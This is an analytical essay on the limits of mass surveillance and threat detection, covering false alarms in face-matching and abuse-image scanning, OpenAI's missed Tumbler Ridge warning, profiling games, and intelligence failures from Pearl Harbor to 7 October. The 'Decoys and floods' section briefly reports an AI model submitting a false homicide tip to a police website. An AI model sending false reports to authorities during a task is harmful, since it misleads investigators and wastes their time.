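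The few errors do not seem to be spread evenly across ethnic groups. The BBC reported that eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. But even if 40% of the people scanned were Black, eight or more of ten random errors would involve Black people only about 1% of the time. Whether chance could explain the imbalance therefore depends heavily on the ethnic mix of the people scanned.

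The number of arrests varies greatly from place to place. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras in Croydon during a six-month pilot, which led to 173 arrests. At that rate, the first 330,000 faces in the railway trial described earlier would have led to about 120 arrests, but Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that there had been no correct alerts by then. The gap is probably due more to who was on the two watchlists, and where those people went, than to the software.

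Scanning for child abuse images also begins with matching, but police discard far more of the results. Most American technology companies send their reports to a national clearinghouse, which forwards them to the country concerned. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 of these reports in 2024 and judged 106,353 (about 52%) relevant under German criminal law.

The other 48% were not all software errors. A fingerprint match can correctly identify a picture that is legal in the country where the user lives, or one that somebody forwarded in outrage. Accuracy falls further with new images and suspected grooming, where the software has nothing to match. A classifier may have to tell whether a person is 17 or 19, or whether a naked child on a beach is in a family photograph, and the picture alone may not be enough to decide. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online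 child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, announced another tool for detecting such material, so the volume of reports may well grow.

A scanning system with a precision of 52% can still be good at distinguishing criminal items from innocent ones. If one scanned item in 100,000 were criminal, that precision would require a likelihood ratio of about 108,000, far higher than any achieved in predicting violence. Even so, police in one country receive nearly 100,000 useless reports a year. That burden is one of the issues in European arguments over whether companies should be allowed, or required, to scan private messages.

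### The missed warning at Tumbler Ridge

Misses usually go unnoticed, but one became public in February 2026, when an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed that an automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers then examined the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police.

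About a dozen OpenAI employees looked at the conversations, which described scenarios of gun violence, and some recommended contacting the Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's leaders decided that the account did not meet their standard, which *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The attacker then opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released their name.

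So the software and at least some of the reviewers had detected the danger, but the case did not meet the company's threshold for telling the police. The company defended its high threshold by arguing that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade privacy (MobileSyrup, 2026). Many people write violent fiction or make angry threats they will never carry out.

Suppose OpenAI had banned 1,000 accounts that looked as worrying as this one, and only one of the owners went on to kill. A threshold low enough to report all of them would have led to 999 false alarms. At the costs assumed earlier, $1,000 for each follow-up and $10,000 of harm to each innocent person, the total would be about $11 million for a chance to save eight lives. Most governments would pay that if the police had a good chance of preventing the attack. With 100,000 such accounts, the cost would pass $1 billion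 and the case for reporting them would be much weaker. OpenAI has not published how many such accounts it has banned.

The company has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary wrote that staff can now identify a risk of imminent violence even if a user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. O'Leary wrote that it would report the June 2025 account under the new rules. Some of the changes predated the shooting, but OpenAI did not answer Global News's question about exactly when it had made them.

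It is easy to write a rule that catches an attacker whose name is already known, so a better test of the new criteria would be to apply them to every account OpenAI banned for violence in 2025 and count how many it would now report. The company's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a review in which software flags conversations, trained staff read them in context and a smaller number go to a deeper investigation, but it gives no figures for how many pass each stage.

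OpenAI later revealed that it made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many reports led to arrests (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so this is roughly one report per million users or fewer, and the threshold for reporting still seems high. Staff time may be another limit. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

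Some reports to law enforcement have led to arrests. The South Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI told the FBI, local police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said that he did not own the guns he had claimed to have. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan, so even this apparent success is hard to count as a prevented killing.

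More evidence about Tumbler Ridge may come from the courts. British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

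### Deterrence and secret successes

Supporters of mass screening can fairly object that these counts leave out its main benefit, deterrence. A plotter who fears that the state is recording every call may give up, or may lose weeks by communicating through couriers. Neither outcome produces an alarm. Deterrence could even make a programme look worse, because it would detect fewer plotters if it scared more of them away from the telephone.

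Researchers could test whether surveillance deters common crimes by putting cameras in some streets and not in others, then comparing offences. Terrorist attacks are too rare for this comparison to show much. The public evidence therefore provides little support for a substantial deterrent effect on terrorism, though it cannot rule one out.

Secret successes are easier to assess, at least for the American telephone programme. By early 2014 the intelligence agencies badly needed good examples, and they could show them to the oversight board without publishing them. The board still found almost no successes, so the agencies probably weren't holding back much better cases. European passenger screening has had no comparable public test.

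Seven years without a foiled plot is also only weak evidence that the telephone programme could not stop major attacks. Even if it stopped one every ten years on average, it would have about an even chance of stopping none in seven. The record is stronger evidence about small plots, which should have turned up more often. A programme's past results provide very little evidence about whether it would stop an attack that might kill millions and come once in a century.

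Tests with planted targets could provide better evidence. When the National Physical Laboratory tested face-matching software for police use, it put its own participants on the watchlist and sent them past the cameras, so it could measure how many the software missed. An agency could similarly add invented travellers with suspicious bookings to passenger data and count how many the software picked out. The result would depend on how closely the invented travellers resembled real plotters.

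## Can a system learn to spot people it has hardly ever seen and who adapt to it?

Planted test cases need to resemble real plotters, but there have been too few plotters for anyone to know what they look like in a database. Even a state that could follow up every false alarm would have to train its software on those few plotters. It would also face opponents who change their behaviour once they learn how the software works.

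### Too few examples

Most prediction software learns from labelled examples. Banks, for instance, train fraud detectors on many thousands of known fraudulent payments a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happen only once or twice every few years. Jonas and Harper use this contrast to argue that attacks are too few and too varied to supply a pattern.

A small set of cases will have many things in common by chance. Suppose a state knows 10,000 facts about each of 30 past plotters, and each fact is true of half the population. If the plotters fall into ten kinds of three each, about 1,250 facts will be true of all three plotters of any one kind by chance. Three cases are too few for software to show which shared facts matter. If all 30 plotters were of the same kind, they would almost never all share a fact by chance.

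The scarcity of real plotters also makes a finished system hard to test. Even if it caught all ten real plotters in a test, none of whom were in its training data, the true share of plotters it detects could still plausibly be as low as 74%.

Martonosi and Barnett (2006) note in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* that during the 2002 hunt for the Washington snipers, data on past serial killers led many people to wrongly believe that the killers were white.

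Jonas and Harper give the example of a list produced soon after 11 September 2001 by Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint. His software searched for people in America with characteristics that he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. The final list named 1,200 people, five of whom were hijackers. A list with one hijacker for every 240 names would have been extraordinarily useful in August 2001, even though, as Jonas and Harper object, more than 99% of the names were wrong. Their much stronger objection is that Asher wrote the rules after the attack, when everyone knew who the hijackers were and how they had operated. Rules written to fit that attack may be useless for finding people who are planning a different one.

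### Doing without examples

Chatham House (2019), a London think tank, argued that predictive AI could help counterterrorism agencies focus on the likeliest threats and so spare most people from invasive monitoring. It acknowledged that algorithms are limited by their data and may be vulnerable to opponents. Since then, several methods have emerged that might help with the shortage of examples.

The oldest approach is anomaly detection, in which software learns from plentiful examples what normal behaviour looks like and flags departures from it. But plotters can try to seem ordinary, and Jonas and Harper add that everyone is unusual in some way. Rare things can also look much like common ones. *Extreme Rare Events Identification Through Jaynes Inferential Approach* compares the problem to finding a bamboo knitting needle in a stack of bamboo shoots. The hijackers of 2001 shared homes, credit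 cards and a frequent flyer number, as many families do. Anomaly detection is more promising when a plot requires a step that hardly anyone else takes, such as growing a dangerous pathogen.

A state could also simulate plots to create training examples. Software trained on them would learn what its designers imagine plotters do. It might become very good at recognising variations on known plots, but nobody could measure how often it would miss a plot the designers had not thought of.

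Language models are a more serious challenge to Jonas and Harper's argument, because a model trained on many texts about weapons and motives may recognise a plan that nobody has ever carried out. Jonas and Harper describe similar reasoning in an example. An informant says that someone visited Afghanistan in June 2001, business records show that the same person later trained as a scuba diver, and a captured computer reveals that al-Qaeda wants divers to mine cruise ships. Together these facts justify an investigation, and seeing why requires understanding what they mean rather than having a thousand earlier cases. Software could now look for such combinations in everyone's records.

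This example depends mostly on the captured plan, though. Without it, a diver who once visited Afghanistan is just someone with an unusual past. A model could generate thousands of possible plots and compare everyone with each of them, but every plot would fit some innocent people, and the false alarms would return.

Software flagged the future Tumbler Ridge attacker, but the attacker had described violence in writing. Recognising a written threat is much easier than inferring intent from purchases and journeys.

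### The Carnival Booth argument

Past cases become even less useful if plotters study the system and adapt to it. The best-known analysis of this problem concerns the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which American airports began using in the late 1990s. CAPS scored passengers against a secret profile, and staff gave extra checks to the highest scorers on each flight and to a few people chosen at random.

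Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, argued that a terrorist group could defeat such a system without learning what was in the profile. The group sends a member on a flight, with no weapon and no harmful plan, to see whether staff single that person out. If they do, the group tries someone else. When it finds a member who repeatedly passes without extra checks, it gives that member the real mission. This can work even if the profile correctly flags nearly everyone in the group, because the group needs only one member whom the profile misses.

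Chakrabarti and Strauss illustrated this with an airport that can give extra checks to 8% of passengers. They assumed that an extra check catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and an ordinary check 25% of the time. The second row below adds a group that has not probed the system and a profile that flags half of attackers. The figure of half is Martonosi and Barnett's rough guess.

| How staff choose the 8% | Chance that the profile flags the attacker | Chance of catching the attacker |
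|---|---|---|
| All at random | none used | 29% |
| 6% by profile, 2% at random, no probing | 50% | 51% |
| 6% by profile, 2% at random, some probing | 6% | 29% |
| 6% by profile, 2% at random, perfect probing | 0% | 26% |

Random checks do better than profiling once probing has reduced a terrorist's chance of being flagged by the profile to below 6%. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's computer simulations, this took about four trips without a flag, even when the profile separated terrorists from other passengers well.

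They concluded that any system of this kind is bound to be less secure than random checks, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. The profile does three percentage points worse than random checks against a group that has probed it perfectly, but 22 points better against a group that has not probed it. With these numbers, profiling is better on average unless more than 88% of attackers probe it perfectly.

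Martonosi and Barnett added that probing can deter attackers. They imagine a lone terrorist who will attack only with at least a 25% chance of success. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging this person, which leads to extra checks. Extra checks catch 85% of attackers, and ordinary checks catch 20%. Without probing, the terrorist has a 41% chance of success and goes ahead. With probing, the terrorist has a 60% chance of being flagged and giving up, and a 40% chance of passing and then attacking with an 80% chance of success. The overall chance of a successful attack falls to 32%.

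This result depends heavily on the terrorist being alone. If the group had a second member who was profiled independently, the chance of at least one passing would be 64%, and the chance of a successful attack would rise to 51%. Martonosi and Barnett reasonably doubt that groups have unlimited members whom the authorities cannot link to one another.

Both papers favour improving the check that everyone goes through. Martonosi and Barnett suppose that ordinary checks catch 20% of attackers, extra checks catch 50%, and the profile flags half of attackers for extra checks, so security stops 35% overall. Improving both kinds of check by five percentage points raises the total to 40%, while improving the profile by five points raises it only to 36.5%. If everyone goes through the same check, a group can't use probing to find a member who is exempt, although it could still look for a weapon that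 the check misses.

Probing also works only if the group learns the result. People know when they are searched at an airport, but a state that secretly read everyone's records could hide whom it had flagged until it acted. Once it acted, those people would usually realize they had been flagged. After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, for example, the attacker opened a second one.

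### When random checks beat a profile

Profiling can waste effort even when nobody adapts to it. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, by Press, considers checkpoints that keep no record of whom they have cleared. If staff check people in proportion to their risk, they need as many checks on average to find the one real threat as if they chose people at random, because they keep checking the same innocent high-risk people. Press showed that the best rule is to check people in proportion to the square root of their risk, so someone 100 times as risky as another person gets ten times as many checks. A state that watched everyone could avoid most of this waste by remembering whom it had cleared.

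Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, replied that security staff usually get only one chance to stop an armed attacker, so they should minimize the probability of missing that person on that trip. In Meng's example, one of 880 people is the attacker, and staff can check 220 people and know everyone's risk accurately. Random checks miss the attacker 75% of the time, Press's rule about 34%, and checking the 220 riskiest people 15%.

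In Meng's calculation, the attacker's identity is fixed. If a group knows the rule and can choose whom to send, it will pick one of the 660 people whom staff never check. The best rule in Meng's example will miss that person every time, while random checks will still miss only 75% of the time.

### Inspection games

Game theorists model this contest as an *inspection game*, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to catch or deter someone who may break a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s. Each side usually does best with a *mixed strategy*, choosing between actions at random with set probabilities, because the other side could exploit any predictable pattern.

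*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Suppose a fare is €3, the fine for travelling without a ticket is €60 and each check costs the operator €1.20. A passenger who pays loses €3 a trip, while one who dodges loses, on average, €60 multiplied by the chance of a check. The two losses are equal when inspectors check 5% of passengers. Everyone does better by dodging if the rate is lower, while a higher rate stops all dodging but makes the operator pay for more checks than it needs.

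A €1.20 check pays for itself only if at least 2% of passengers are dodging the fare, since each dodger caught pays a €60 fine. The game therefore settles with inspectors checking 5% of passengers at random and passengers dodging on 2% of trips, because neither side can then gain by changing its behaviour alone.

Munich's check rate was close to what the formula recommends, but the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time.

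The same reasoning gives the detection rate needed to deter a violation. If a violator gains *d* by getting away with it and loses *b* by getting caught, the chance of detection must exceed *d*/(*b* + *d*). That is 50% if the gain and loss are equal, and 90% if the gain is nine times the loss. For an attacker who expects to die and doesn't mind failing, *b* is close to zero, so the detection rate would have to be close to 100%. Few groups may be that indifferent to failure. Martonosi and Barnett cite a RAND report which argued that terrorist groups greatly fear a humiliating failure.

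A similar game shows how much a profile helps against opponents who know it. Suppose that ten of every 100 travellers fit the profile, staff can check ten people, and a check always finds a weapon. The attackers can send a reliable member who fits the profile, or someone who doesn't fit but has a 20% chance of backing out. If staff check at random, the attackers send the reliable member and succeed 90% of the time. If staff check only people who fit, the attackers send the person who doesn't fit and succeed 80% of the time. Staff do best by checking about 27% of those who fit and 8% of everyone else. The attackers then succeed about 73% of the time, whichever person they send. If the attackers could easily find reliable people who didn't fit, using the profile would be no better than checking at random.

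### Decoys and floods

An opponent can create false alarms instead of hiding. Suppose investigators receive 1,000 alarms a week, ten of them real, and can check them all. If someone adds 9,000 false alarms that investigators can't tell from the real ones, they will reach only about one of the ten real threats each week. The software still detects threats as well as before, but investigators never check most of its correct alarms.

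Human reviewers may also become less accurate when real threats are rare among the cases they check. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake identity documents, people made more mistakes on whichever kind of case was rarer, even when it made up 20% of the total. The researchers expected larger effects at real checkpoints, where they estimated that fewer than 1% of documents are fake.

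The clearest recent example of a flood was accidental. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child abuse images, received 21.3 million reports in 2025, of which more than 1.5 million were connected to generative AI. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of those, and none contained information that investigators could act on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that some other technology companies had also distracted investigators from valid cases by sending them harmless pictures.

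Amazon had found suspected child abuse material in data it had gathered to train AI models, and none of its reports concerned AI-generated images, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. Many people nevertheless took the surge as evidence of a wave of AI-generated abuse images. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, partly blamed the reporting form, which used a single checkbox for very different kinds of AI-related case. Amazon says it has since substantially reduced its false positive rate and will include more useful details where it has them.

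An AI system generated a false report in October 2026, again apparently by accident. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a police website. A spam filter removed the tip before any detective saw it, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

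A single stray tip is much easier to handle than thousands of plausible ones sent to waste police time. A filter strict enough to remove the false tips would probably also remove some from real witnesses. But a deliberate flood is risky for the sender, because a sudden rise in reports can alert the police that something is happening, and a state that watched everyone could trace many of the messages to their source. Decoys that involve a purchase or a journey also cost far more than text, so flooding is a greater danger to tip lines and message scanning than to searches for physical materials.

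## Why have agencies missed attacks when they already held the clues?

A real warning can get lost among false ones even when nobody is sending decoys. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the American research organisation RAND, made this argument about Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she called information that pointed to the attack a *signal* and everything that pointed elsewhere *noise*.

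Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic messages, some of which showed an interest in the ships at Hawaii. But History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* says that other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and that earlier false alarms had made Americans less alert. Stanford University Press' summary of *Pearl Harbor* adds that the relevant intelligence was spread across several agencies, where bureaucracy delayed some of it and secrecy rules kept some from circulating. On the morning of the attack, a radar station on Oahu detected the approaching aircraft, but the officer who took the report assumed they were American bombers due from California.

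Noise only partly explains why American officials missed the signs of the attack on Pearl Harbor. In the foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that the danger lay in a "poverty of expectations", when officials watch for a few familiar threats and overlook more likely ones. Better sorting can separate signals from noise, but it does little to help officials who have already ruled out the threat those signals point to.

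### Clues to the attacks of 11 September

The intelligence committees of both houses of Congress jointly investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Joint Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* reports that no agency had information giving the time, place and nature of the attacks. The agencies had only fragments, which they mishandled for four main reasons: too much material for too few staff, information that did not reach the right people, real or imagined legal barriers, and a failure to think of such an attack at all.

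Many people might have found Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi before an FBI agent was given 30 days to find al-Mihdhar. The NSA had al-Hazmi's full name in early 1999, from communications involving a suspected terrorist facility, but judged the information too minor to report. In January 2000 the CIA learned that al-Mihdhar had an American visa, but it put neither man on a watchlist. In March a CIA station cabled that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, later testified that nobody read the cable, which was labeled "information only". According to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report on the attacks, several people opened the cable and did nothing.

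In June 2001, analysts from the CIA and FBI headquarters showed photographs of al-Mihdhar to FBI agents in New York who were investigating the bombing of the warship USS Cole. The CIA analyst knew about the visa and the flight to Los Angeles, but nobody asked what he knew and he didn't volunteer it. The FBI analyst knew of NSA reports linking al-Mihdhar to the suspected terrorist facility, but thought the rules forbade sharing them with criminal investigators. Two days after the meeting, al-Mihdhar got a new visa.

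When one of the New York agents asked in August to join the search, headquarters refused, citing the "wall" between intelligence and criminal work. The 9/11 Commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules and that the agent could have taken part. The main problem in this case was a failure to share information, made worse by a misreading of the law. The volume of information explains little besides the neglected cable.

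Sharing also failed in the case of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks. From April 2001 the CIA was studying someone known as "Mukhtar", who seemed to be planning terrorist operations. In June it received a report that Mohammed was recruiting people to join colleagues already in the United States. A cable of 28 August gave Mohammed's nickname as Mukhtar, but nobody connected the reports. The CIA had given his case to a unit that hunted fugitives, and no unit was responsible for interpreting new information about him.

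On 10 July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix sent a memo suggesting that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He asked headquarters to list the schools, contact them, discuss the theory with other agencies and seek authority to check students' visas. Only three of the eight people he addressed it to remembered reading it before the attacks. He told the Joint Inquiry that he had expected it to go to the bottom of the pile because headquarters was overworked. He had no reliable way to search the FBI's files, so he didn't know that another office had raised a similar concern in 1998. These failures happened mostly because the FBI had more material than it could handle. The 9/11 Commission doubted that headquarters would have uncovered the plot even if it had followed his advice.

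FBI agents lost time investigating Zacarias Moussaoui because they misunderstood the law. A Minnesota flight school reported him in August because he knew little about flying but wanted to train on a Boeing 747 simulator. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying, and the FBI agents, who suspected a hijacking, wanted to search his belongings. They believed that a foreign-intelligence warrant required a link to a "recognised" foreign power, so they tried to connect Chechen rebels to al-Qaeda. This was unnecessary because the law covered agents of any international terrorist group. According to his later indictment, Moussaoui's belongings included letters signed by the owner of the flat in Malaysia where al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar had met other al-Qaeda members. Ahmed Ressam, a convicted terrorist who had planned to bomb Los Angeles airport, was already helping investigators. He could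 have identified Moussaoui from an Afghan training camp, but the FBI learned this only after the attacks.

The best-known clue to the 11 September attacks is probably the weakest. On 10 September 2001, the NSA intercepted two messages in Arabic which, according to CBS News, said "tomorrow is zero hour" and "the match begins tomorrow", but it did not translate them until 12 September. Buncombe (2002), in *US intercepted al-Qa'ida warning on 10 September*, reported that the NSA had treated them as "high priority" but not "top priority". The agency had too many messages to translate them all promptly, but a faster translation might not have helped much. The NSA's director, Hayden (2002), in *Statement for the Record*, testified that the agency had reported more than 30 warnings of something imminent that summer, and none had matched an attack. He also noted that an Afghan resistance leader had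 just been killed, which the speakers might have had in mind.

After 30 such false alarms, a common rule of thumb would give the next alarm about a 3% chance of being real. A 3% chance of losing 3,000 lives would justify an expensive response, but the messages named no target or method, so nobody could have known how to respond.

Agencies missed the significance of the flight-school clues mainly because they had not imagined the attack in enough detail. They had received reports about using aircraft as weapons since at least 1994. In 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration considered a suicide hijacking but judged it unlikely, because hijackers could not use it to bargain for the release of prisoners. The CIA's counterterrorism centre never worked through how such an attack might happen. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* argues that doing so would soon have shown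 that al-Qaeda needed a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet. The agencies could then have looked for terrorists taking flying lessons, and both the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest would have matched what they were looking for.

### The Christmas Day bomb and the 7 October attack

Many reforms after 2001 aimed to make agencies share more information. Yet on 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, boarded an airliner to Detroit with explosives in his underwear. The bomb failed to go off properly, and people on board overpowered him. The previous month, his father had told American officials in Nigeria that he feared his son had joined extremists in Yemen. Separately, the NSA had intercepted talk of al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch preparing a Nigerian for an attack.

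Officials entered Abdulmutallab in a terrorism database of about half a million people, but did not add him to the much shorter no-fly list. Someone also misspelled his name, so the State Department at first believed he had no valid visa. A White House review in January 2010 concluded that the agencies had generally shared what they knew but had failed to connect it. The Senate intelligence committee later listed 14 points of failure, including inadequate name searches and analysts who focused on threats inside Yemen. Agencies were sharing more than they had in 2001, but they still struggled with the volume of information and expected too narrow a range of threats.

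On 7 October 2023, Hamas gunmen broke out of Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan, a document of about 40 pages, more than a year earlier. The plan described a rocket barrage, drones that would disable cameras and automatic guns along the border, and gunmen crossing on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. Hamas followed it closely. Israeli officers had read the plan, but many thought Hamas could not carry it out.

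In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the group's plan to attack Israel. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised the analyst's work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The Israeli military later found in its own inquiry that it had wrongly believed Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war.

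This belief affected both what Israel collected and how officers interpreted it. Unit 8200 had reportedly stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios about a year before the attack because it thought this was a waste of effort. The night before the attack, dozens of phones in Gaza reportedly switched to Israeli SIM cards, but the same thing had happened before without an attack.

The plan was specific enough to suggest modest precautions, such as more troops near the fence and a backup for the cameras, that would have been worth taking even if an attack was unlikely. The officers who doubted the plan had some reason to, since armies write many plans they never use and this one had no date.

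### Did collection outrun analysis?

Critics of bulk collection often say that agencies gather more than they can understand, and some intelligence staff have agreed. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and published by The Intercept include a 2011 article in which an NSA employee warned of "analysis paralysis", saying the agency had endless possibilities but struggled to choose the best ones. According to a British document from around 2010, MI5, the domestic security service, was collecting significantly more than it could exploit and might miss life-saving information it already had.

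The Joint Inquiry found many signs of overload before the attacks of 2001. The NSA had some 1,500 formal requirements for information, broken down into almost 200,000 smaller items. Its language analysts still did most of their work with pencil and paper, and many kept notes on index cards. The FBI had not reviewed or translated 35% of the Arabic material it had gathered under foreign-intelligence warrants. The CIA's counterterrorism centre had five analysts working full time on al-Qaeda in 2001, and the FBI had one strategic analyst. Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, told the 9/11 Commission that he wished he had had 500 analysts studying the bin Laden threat instead of two.

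These complaints show that staff were overstretched, but not that collecting less would have caught more plotters. In one important case the agencies had too little data. Al-Mihdhar telephoned the suspected terrorist facility while living in the United States. The NSA had information about the calls but did not work out where he was calling from, and its policy was to avoid intercepting communications between people in America and abroad. The FBI traced the calls through telephone company records after the attacks. Officials later used this gap to defend collecting everyone's telephone records, but the Joint Inquiry noted that the NSA could have sought a court order for this kind of surveillance.

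Overload also doesn't explain the New York meeting, where a few people in one room had much of the decisive information between them, or the Hamas plan, which the right officers had read. The volume of information was probably the main problem with the Phoenix memo, the cable about al-Hazmi and the search for Abdulmutallab. Institutional barriers mattered more in the rest of the al-Mihdhar case, as did wrong assumptions in Israel.

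### Allowing for hindsight

Knowing how an event turned out makes the earlier clues look more obvious than they were, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known historical conflict and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. Wohlstetter had already described the effect in her study of Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear".

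It is fairer to judge a missed clue by asking what rule would have caught it and how many harmless cases that rule would also have caught. A rule that treated every aviation student from the Middle East as a suspect would have flagged many harmless people, because such students were common, as the Federal Aviation Administration noted at the time. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of threats.

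The failure to watchlist al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar looks bad even without hindsight. CIA guidance from December 1999 had reminded staff to add suspected terrorists to the watchlist. After the attacks, the CIA reviewed more than 1,500 reports that it had not sent to the State Department, identified 150 suspected terrorists in them, and added 58 names to the watchlist. Following this guidance would therefore have taken little work and kept the watchlist manageable.

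The 9/11 Commission thought watchlisting alone was unlikely to have stopped the attacks, since neither man was a pilot and al-Qaeda had adapted when other members failed to enter the country. It thought that detaining the men in August could have derailed the plot, but that the FBI would have needed luck as well as skill to find them.

### Language models in intelligence agencies

Agencies now use AI to deal with the volume of data. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said their staff used it to summarise, generate ideas and identify important information in a "sea of data". *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 article by the London campaign group Privacy International, recounts these statements and adds that agencies can probably use AI to map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. The group's accompanying report adds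 translation to the likely uses in Britain. It relies partly on assumptions drawn from other countries and from what AI tools can do, because the agencies publish so little. There is no public measure of how many threats these tools have found or missed.

Language models also let analysts search a large collection in ordinary language, without guessing the right search term or spelling. This could weaken legal protections as well as practical barriers. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that using the models for foreign intelligence surveillance erodes rules meant to protect Americans' civil liberties.

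The table gives a rough judgement of what today's models could have done with each clue, assuming they had access to the relevant files.

| Clue | What a model might have done | What would still have been difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Cable about al-Hazmi's flight | Read it and proposed watchlisting him | Finding him, since he was already in the country |
| Reports about "Mukhtar" | Matched the nickname to Mohammed | Finding his recruits |
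| Phoenix memo | Found the similar concern from 1998 | Getting headquarters to act on a hunch |
| Moussaoui's belongings | Pointed out that agents had misread the law | Convincing headquarters and a judge |
| Messages of 10 September | Translated them the same day | Working out the target and method |
| Warnings about Abdulmutallab | Connected the misspelled name and partial descriptions | Deciding whether to stop him flying |
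| Hamas's attack plan | Compared it with the July exercise, as the analyst did | Persuading commanders to believe it |

A model can find only the clues in files it can read. With access to only the FBI's files, it would not have found al-Mihdhar's visa in the CIA's. Giving one system access to everything would remove many of the barriers between agencies, but it would also give a spy or hacker a single place to steal from, which is one reason the barriers exist.

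Summaries can lose important details too. On 4 September 2001 the FBI sent other agencies a summary of the facts about Moussaoui, but left out the case agent's belief that Moussaoui planned to hijack an aircraft. A person wrote that summary, and a model told to stick to established facts might well leave out that belief too.

Models are likely to help least when decision-makers disbelieve a correct warning. If software had reached the same conclusion as the Israeli analyst in July 2023, the same colonel would still have had to believe it. He might have trusted it more if it had a good record, but major attacks are too rare for any system to build much of one. British intelligence bodies commissioned CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), which examined how to communicate AI-enriched intelligence to senior officials while keeping it rigorous, transparent and reliable.

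An analyst with an uncertain warning must decide whether to raise the alarm now or wait for more evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models this choice mathematically and applies the model to Pearl Harbor. Waiting may make the warning more convincing, but it leaves less time to act. Agreeing on small precautions in advance would make the choice easier, because commanders could then reinforce a border for a night without first believing that an attack was likely.

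## Does encryption stop governments from seeing what they need to see?

In most of the failures described above, an agency failed to use information it could read. With encryption, an agency may hold a message it cannot read. Since the 1990s, governments have argued with technology companies over whether the companies must keep messages readable for the police. The current dispute is about *end-to-end encryption*, in which only the sender's and receiver's devices hold the keys. WhatsApp and Signal both use it by default.

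### How end-to-end encryption works

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a message. When they installed the app, each of their phones picked a private key, a very large random number that never leaves the phone. Each phone then calculated a public key from the private key and uploaded the public key to the company's server. Alice's phone downloads Bob's public key and combines it with her private key to get a secret number. Bob's phone combines his private key with her public key and gets the same number.

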